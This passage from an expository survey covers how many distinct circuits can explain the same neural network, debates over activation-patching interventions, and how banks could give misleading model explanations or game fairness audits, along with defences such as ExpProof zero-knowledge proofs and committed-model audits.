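| Layers of five neurons instead of two | Median rose from 38 to 910,000 | Median rose from 8 to 3,700 |
| Training on several gates at once | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change | Fell up to four gates, then no clear change |
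| Noise added to the training inputs | Average rose from 107,000 to 285,000 | No clear change |

In the experiment with networks of different sizes, none had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training on several gates probably helps because the network has less spare capacity and each neuron has to serve more purposes. Training the networks to a much lower error reduced the number of matching algorithms only slightly.

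Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each one, joined to the complete earlier layers, reproduces the whole network's output, so the problem isn't limited to logic gates. But these combined circuits are far from the compact explanations researchers want.

### Circuits in language models

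Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for alternatives to one they have found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task alone, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. The resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each circuit alone chose the right name every time. When the researchers removed either circuit, the rest of GPT-2 was right only about 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

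The few connections that all the circuits share seem to be disproportionately important. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but a circuit made of just those 11 was right more than 90% of the time. A circuit made of just three of them reached 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from GPT-2 barely reduced its accuracy, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Chen and colleagues conclude that no connection is indispensable, partly because they found good circuits containing none of the three when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. They found no such circuit for the combined task.

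In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer a milder interpretation of such differences. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model continues a repeated sequence. Circuits found with rare words looked different from those found with common words, yet they worked about equally well on both. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers therefore interpret the circuits as different samples of one mechanism. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that they had trained to follow two separate rules.

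The company Goodfire showed that removing 18 neurons from a language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". This demonstration led Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, to study how many neurons such a change needs. Yavuz used three smaller models and questions with an intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model must first get from the tower to France. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the intermediate step, such as which country the tower is in. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

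Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but only 4 of 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation.

Whether a part seems to matter can also depend on how researchers remove it. In a separate test by Yavuz, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from other questions had almost no effect, because the neurons were about equally active whatever the question. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) concludes that the best circuit is undefined until researchers specify how they remove parts and measure success. Makou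 and colleagues found that circuits scored up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing connection of the selected parts instead of only the listed ones.

The similarity between circuits also depends on the size of their components. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are similar across examples, but also across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples.

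### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Concepts are often spread over many neurons, so researchers also replace activations along a single direction (a weighted combination of neurons). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that replacing activations this way can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

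Their simplest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the activations $(h_1,h_2,h_3) = (x,0,x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third neuron carries the number to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose we run the network on 1 and want to make it behave as if the input were 5. Replacing the third activation with 5 works. But so does replacing the part of the activations that lies along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the other two neurons:

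$$(1,0,1) + \left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1), \qquad 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The first neuron's activation differs between the inputs. The intervention copies this difference into the second neuron, which passes it on. No real input produces the activations (3, 2, 1), so the intervention takes the model outside its normal range, as the test points of LIME and SHAP do.

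Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the task with two names. They searched for a direction that encodes which name comes first, in a layer that earlier research had found unimportant for the task. Intervening along this direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, although replacing the whole layer's activations didn't reduce it at all. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction in the main stream of information between layers. There, the same step lowered the reduction only from 140.7% to 127.5%, where a reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They consider this second direction genuine, so they don't reject the method altogether.

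In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) report similar results for GPT-2 but object to calling such effects an "illusion". They regard them as facts about how networks represent information. They also apply the check to the third neuron of the small network. Once they remove the part that cannot affect the output, the intervention gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the neuron that obviously carries the number.

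That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than before. If we rescale it to length 1, the intervention gives 5 again, but so does the suspicious direction. Either way, the check doesn't single out the third neuron. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example, because a different choice of coordinates swaps the roles of the directions.

The two groups also disagree about how strong the GPT-2 evidence is. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the main stream. Wu and colleagues take the low figure as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several components usually share a signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is significant. In a further experiment on factual knowledge, Makelov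 and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues doubt that the results would hold for other facts.

The GPT-2 results support a modest version of the original argument. A successful intervention shows that part of the network can cause a behavior, but not that it does so on ordinary inputs.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that many explanations pass the tests. One option is to accept any explanation that lets people predict or control the network. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour may need only one circuit that works. But a regulator who wants to know whether a network uses race needs more, because a circuit without race shows only that the network could have reached the same decisions without it.

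Someone who wants a unique explanation could choose the simplest one. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, this criterion didn't narrow the explanations down to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Requiring a unique explanation may be unreasonable, since, as they point out, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

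They see more promise in stricter causal tests, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that such tests also depend on an assumption. To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and they usually allow only linear mappings. The paper proves that if researchers allow any mapping, practically any network matches any algorithm, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can itself do the computation that the network is supposed to be doing. In its experiments, even language models with random weights matched an algorithm for the two-name task perfectly. Restricting the mapping avoids this problem but may miss information that the network stores in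 a more complicated way.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses the narrower problem that circuits can change considerably when researchers replace the examples used to find them with equivalent ones, and it proposes guarantees of stability. As with the certified heat maps in the previous section, a stable explanation may not be the only one.

### Steering the choice of circuit

This work mainly shows that many explanations can fit the same network, rather than that anyone has used this to mislead. But in the language-model studies, the circuit found depended on choices that a provider could exploit. The penalty that Chen and colleagues used to find alternative circuits could keep chosen connections out of a circuit. They also got different circuits by changing the order in which a search program visited the model's parts, or by changing only the names in the example sentences. They didn't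 test whether a provider could use any of this to hide something specific, such as reliance on a sensitive attribute.

Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained image networks so that a standard method found different circuits, while the networks' accuracy stayed about the same. This worked less well when they targeted several circuits at once, and they leave defences to future research. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) had already shown that someone can build a network whose feature visualizations, pictures meant to show what a neuron responds to, are unrelated to the network's behaviour on natural images. The paper considers an audit in which the company can change the model but not the interpretability method. As with networks retrained to change their heat maps, an auditor who receives only the altered network has no original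 to compare it with.

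## Proofs that an explanation was computed as declared, and what outside audits can establish

A researcher looking for circuits can inspect the whole network, but a refused loan applicant usually sees only one decision and one explanation, both sent from a computer that the bank controls. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the applicant to someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people for their skin colour will invent a different reason that they are likely to accept.

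### A reason invented for one person

Le Merrer and Trédan divide a model's features into legitimate ones and discriminatory ones, which the provider wants to hide. They call a model legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision. They assume an applicant can check whether the explanation fits her own data and decision. She can't check whether the same reason leads to the same decision for other people.

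The provider first makes its decision with a discriminatory model. It then builds a legitimate model that gives the applicant the same decision, and explains that model instead. A suitable model always exists because it only has to match one decision. If the applicant was refused, for example, the model could refuse only her and approve everyone else. Half of all legitimate yes-or-no models would work, since each one that approves her can be paired with one that refuses her.

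Most of these models would produce strange explanations, so the researchers also give a method for decision trees. It deletes every question about a discriminatory feature and keeps the branch the person would have taken. In an example from the journal version of the paper, Le Merrer (2020), a club admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. A disguised guest over 60 hears that the club doesn't admit people in disguise, while a younger one hears that it does. Each explanation is consistent with what its recipient can see, and neither mentions age.

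### Pairs of answers that contradict each other

The two guests form an incoherent pair, two cases with the same legitimate features but different decisions. Only discriminatory models have such pairs, and they always have at least one. Exposing the provider therefore takes at least two answers, and trying every possible input would always be enough.

To see how many questions this takes in practice, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German Credit. They replaced sensitive features in 50 people's records with values from the others' records and counted how often the decision changed. If a share $p$ of these changes reverses the decision, the chance of missing every incoherent pair in $n$ tries is $(1-p)^n$. For a 99% chance of finding one, an auditor needs

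$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Feature replaced | Decisions reversed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Foreign worker status | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The paper reports higher numbers, from 160 to 2,555, but these correspond to 99.9% confidence, not the stated 99%. Even the lower numbers probably exaggerate the difficulty, because many of the replacements must have swapped a value for an identical one, which can't reveal anything. An auditor would change the feature every time.

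Strong discrimination is much easier to find. Suppose changing the sex on every man's application to female lowers the approval rate from 60% to 40% and never turns a refusal into an approval. Then 20% of pairs are incoherent, and 21 pairs are enough to detect the discrimination.

An applicant may still struggle to run this test, because a bank can block anyone who submits hundreds of made-up applications. The test also misses proxies, so a model that penalises graduates of women's colleges counts as legitimate if it ignores the applicant's sex. Because the test compares only decisions, it supports the argument by Bordt and colleagues that an auditor who can query a model doesn't need the bank's explanation.

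### Pooling what applicants receive

Applicants who can't query the model could share their decisions and explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many applicants would have to do so. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold, such as "the bank refuses applicants who earn under 20,000 euros and have missed a payment". The group can test this rule on other members who fit the description. If 1% of applicants fit it, the group needs about 10,000 members to find 100 who do.

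Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of applicants needed is roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. To show how small that share can be, they construct data with $d$ features that lie on three nested spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball around it either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in the ball or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.2 billion.

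One analysis concludes that a group without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. This is a worst-case result, and rule-like explanations can still be checked when the data have few features. The analysis doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't specify a region where they apply. Even a successful check would show only that the explanations match the model locally, and a provider could still choose misleading explanations that match.

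### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptography could help, since it already lets customers check work done on computers they don't trust. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) used two standard tools to build such a system for explanations.

A cryptographic commitment binds the bank to one model without revealing it. The bank runs the model's weights through a cryptographic function and publishes the short string that comes out. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't find different weights that produce the same one. If it later swaps the model, the new weights won't match the published string.

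A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or not as he likes, and shows them to you again, and you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

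In ExpProof, the bank sends a short file instead of playing many rounds, but the guarantees are similar. An honest bank can always produce a valid proof, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of producing one. The applicant learns nothing about the weights beyond what the decision and explanation reveal, so a bank can't object that the proof would expose its trade secrets.

### How ExpProof works

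The system proves that the bank ran a version of LIME correctly on the model that made the decision.

1. The bank publishes the model's structure and the LIME settings. It also publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends her application and a random number of her own.
3. The bank adds the two numbers and uses the sum as the key to a function that generates LIME's random draws. It chose its own number before seeing hers, so it can't steer the result.
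4. The bank computes the decision on her application, runs LIME with these draws and lists the features with the largest coefficients.
5. The bank sends her the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed all these steps with the committed weights. Her computer checks the proof.

Proving a calculation takes far longer than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. For example, the bank doesn't prove how it found LIME's best linear model, only that no other could be much better. The best model has the lowest value of $\ell(w)$, a weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients. A related function $g(v)$ never exceeds that lowest value, $\ell(w^*)$, for any permitted $v$. The bank supplies a $v$ for which

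$$\ell(w) - \ell(w^*) \;\leq\; \ell(w) - g(v) \;\leq\; \epsilon.$$

If the bank's model has $\ell(w) = 0.500$ and $g(v) = 0.499$, no other linear model can improve on it by more than 0.001. The proof only has to verify these two numbers and show that $v$ is permitted.

### Cost and fidelity

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on the Adult Income, German Credit and Taiwanese credit card data, using neural networks with two layers of 16 units and random forests of five or six trees. The proof software required rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%. The table gives the computing resources needed for one explanation with 300 altered cases.

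| Model and method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network, BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest, LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.3 KB |

The bank does nearly all the work. At 1.17 minutes each, 10,000 explanations run one after another would take the researchers' server about eight days. This seems manageable for a lender, but the networks had fewer than a thousand weights each, and larger models would take longer.

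BorderLIME addresses a weakness of ordinary LIME. If an applicant is far from being approved, the model also rejects all the altered versions of her application, so LIME has no difference in decisions to explain. BorderLIME moves away from her application in several random directions, in small steps, until the decision changes. It then runs LIME at the nearest point where it changed.

Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity on 1,000 artificial cases close to the applicant. They compared four versions of LIME, which drew altered cases from a normal or a uniform distribution, with or without extra weight on nearby cases. The differences were small compared with the variation between applicants. They recommend normal draws with equal weights, which avoid the extra computation needed to prove the weights, and the table shows this version. BorderLIME was at least as faithful as ordinary LIME, and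 sometimes more so.

With 5,000 altered cases instead of 300, fidelity rose on all the datasets. The paper gives proving times only for 300, so it doesn't show how much longer the proofs would take with 5,000. An explanation can also have high fidelity without being informative. If the model refuses everyone near the applicant, an explanation that always predicts refusal agrees with it perfectly.

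### What the proof rules out and what it leaves open

A bank that invents a new model for each applicant can't produce valid ExpProof proofs, because the invented models won't match the model it committed to.

| What the bank might do | Does the proof prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Explain a different model from the one that made the decision | Yes |
| Use different models for different applicants | Yes, if they all check against the same commitment |
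| Change LIME's settings for one applicant | Yes |
| Rerun LIME until the draws are convenient | Yes, if the applicant chooses her own random number |
| Try many models or settings before committing | No |
| Commit to a model trained to mislead LIME | No |
| Use a method that doesn't answer the applicant's question | No |
| Choose biased reference data, for a method that needs them | No |

The condition on random numbers can fail when applicants use the bank's own app. If the app picks their numbers, the bank can try many and keep the one that gives the best explanation. Independent software would prevent this.

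Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't stop a bank from training a model to give innocent-looking explanations. A classifier that behaves differently on LIME's test points would pass, because its misleading explanation is LIME's correct output. They point to zero-knowledge proofs of training, which can show that a bank trained its model by a declared procedure. But a bank could still try several honest procedures and declare whichever gives the most convenient result, as in X-hacking.

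Their version of LIME uses no reference data. A similar system for SHAP could make the bank commit to its comparison cases, which would stop it from changing them for each applicant. But the proof would be just as valid for a sample with 90 high earners and 10 low earners as for a representative one, so an auditor would still have to draw or inspect the sample.

### Audits with a secret answer key

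A proof can't show that the committed model is fair, so someone still has to examine the model's decisions. One option is the audit by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues described in the section on rule lists, which compares the company's answers with a secret set of known outcomes.

Suppose an auditor knows the outcomes of 1,000 past loans, 500 to men and 500 to women. The bank's model would approve 300 of the men and 200 of the women. To hide the gap, the bank tells the auditor that it would approve another 100 women. The best available models are wrong about 20% of such loans, so the auditor accuses the bank of lying only if its answers contradict more than 200 of the outcomes. The bank's honest answers would contradict 150 of them.

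The bank can choose 100 women to whom its model gave about even odds of repaying. About half of them repaid, so changing the model's answers corrects some 50 errors and creates about 50 new ones. The total stays near 150, and the bank passes. If the task were so easy that the auditor tolerated only 20 errors, the model would give even odds to very few people, and most of the 100 changes would create errors. This is probably why the hidden unfairness fell to zero in the simulated audits of smile recognition.

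Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that the company recognises the auditor's questions and sees them all before answering, which is pessimistic. They also assume that an honest company always passes, and that at least one set of fair answers would pass, since otherwise the auditor could call the company unfair without asking it anything.

They also calculate the chance of catching a company that changes as few answers as possible to look fair. The chance is zero if the auditor's own answer key shows no gap between the groups, because making the company's answers fair only brings them closer to the key. The chance is one if even the nearest fair set of answers is as far from the key as the auditor tolerates. Both results assume that an honest company is equally likely to give any set of answers within the tolerance. Real models make similar mistakes to one another, so the results are a rough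 guide at best.

### Changing the model after the audit

A company can also answer the auditor honestly and then replace the model. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how much unfairness the company could add if it kept the same decisions for everyone the auditor had checked. They assume that the company wants the largest possible parity gap and can freely change its decisions about everyone else.

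To widen the gap, it would approve people it had refused in the favoured group and refuse people it had approved in the other. Let $N$ be the number of such people, $B$ the number of people the auditor checks, and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even against the best choice of people to check, the company can increase the gap by at least

$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\; 0\right\}.$$

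In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, the bank approved 300 of 500 people in group A and 200 of 500 in group B. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 it had refused in A and refusing the 200 it had approved in B, so $N$ is 400. If the auditor checks 200 of these people, the bank can still add (400 − 200)/500, or 40 percentage points, to the original gap of 20. The auditor has to check all 400 to prevent any increase.

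An auditor would do worse in practice, because she doesn't know which 400 people matter until she has seen the decisions. If she checks 200 applicants at random, only about 80 will be among the 400, and the bank can add about 64 points. Verma and colleagues cite a proof from 2024 that no strategy beats random sampling when the company's models are flexible enough. Their own method for choosing whom to check did better than random sampling, but it first sorts everyone in the dataset by the model's decision, which an auditor with limited queries couldn't do.

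A company has more room if the auditor's sample must also estimate the original gap accurately. With 100 people from each group and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula implies that the bank could add 55 points instead of 40. This is still optimistic for the auditor, because the formula requires only the size of the gap to be right, not its direction. The auditor's best sample would show group B ahead by 25 points when group A is really ahead by 20. If the sample had to show the right group ahead, it could include at most 85 of the 400 people, and the bank could add 63 points.

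These are worst cases. A bank that approved everyone in one group and nobody in the other would lose money, and anyone who counted its approvals would notice. With ordinary models, the company also can't change one person's decision without affecting similar people. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to logistic regressions or small neural networks, it could add less unfairness than the theory allows. On COMPAS, a logistic regression could be changed very little after about 50 people had been checked.

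### Auditing a committed model

A commitment would prevent both kinds of deception if the bank had to prove that every decision came from the committed model. The bank couldn't give the auditor different answers from those it gave customers, and it couldn't replace the model without publishing a new commitment. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention cryptographic audits of this kind, but describe them as not yet adopted and as more intrusive and technically restrictive than their own approach.

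The auditor's task would then be much simpler. With 500 randomly chosen applicants from each group, she could measure a parity gap like the one in the example to within about 6 points. The result would also hold for later applicants if they resembled the earlier ones and the bank kept the same model. Proving a decision alone should also take much less computation than proving an explanation, since ExpProof has to verify the model's output on 300 altered cases as well as on the real one.
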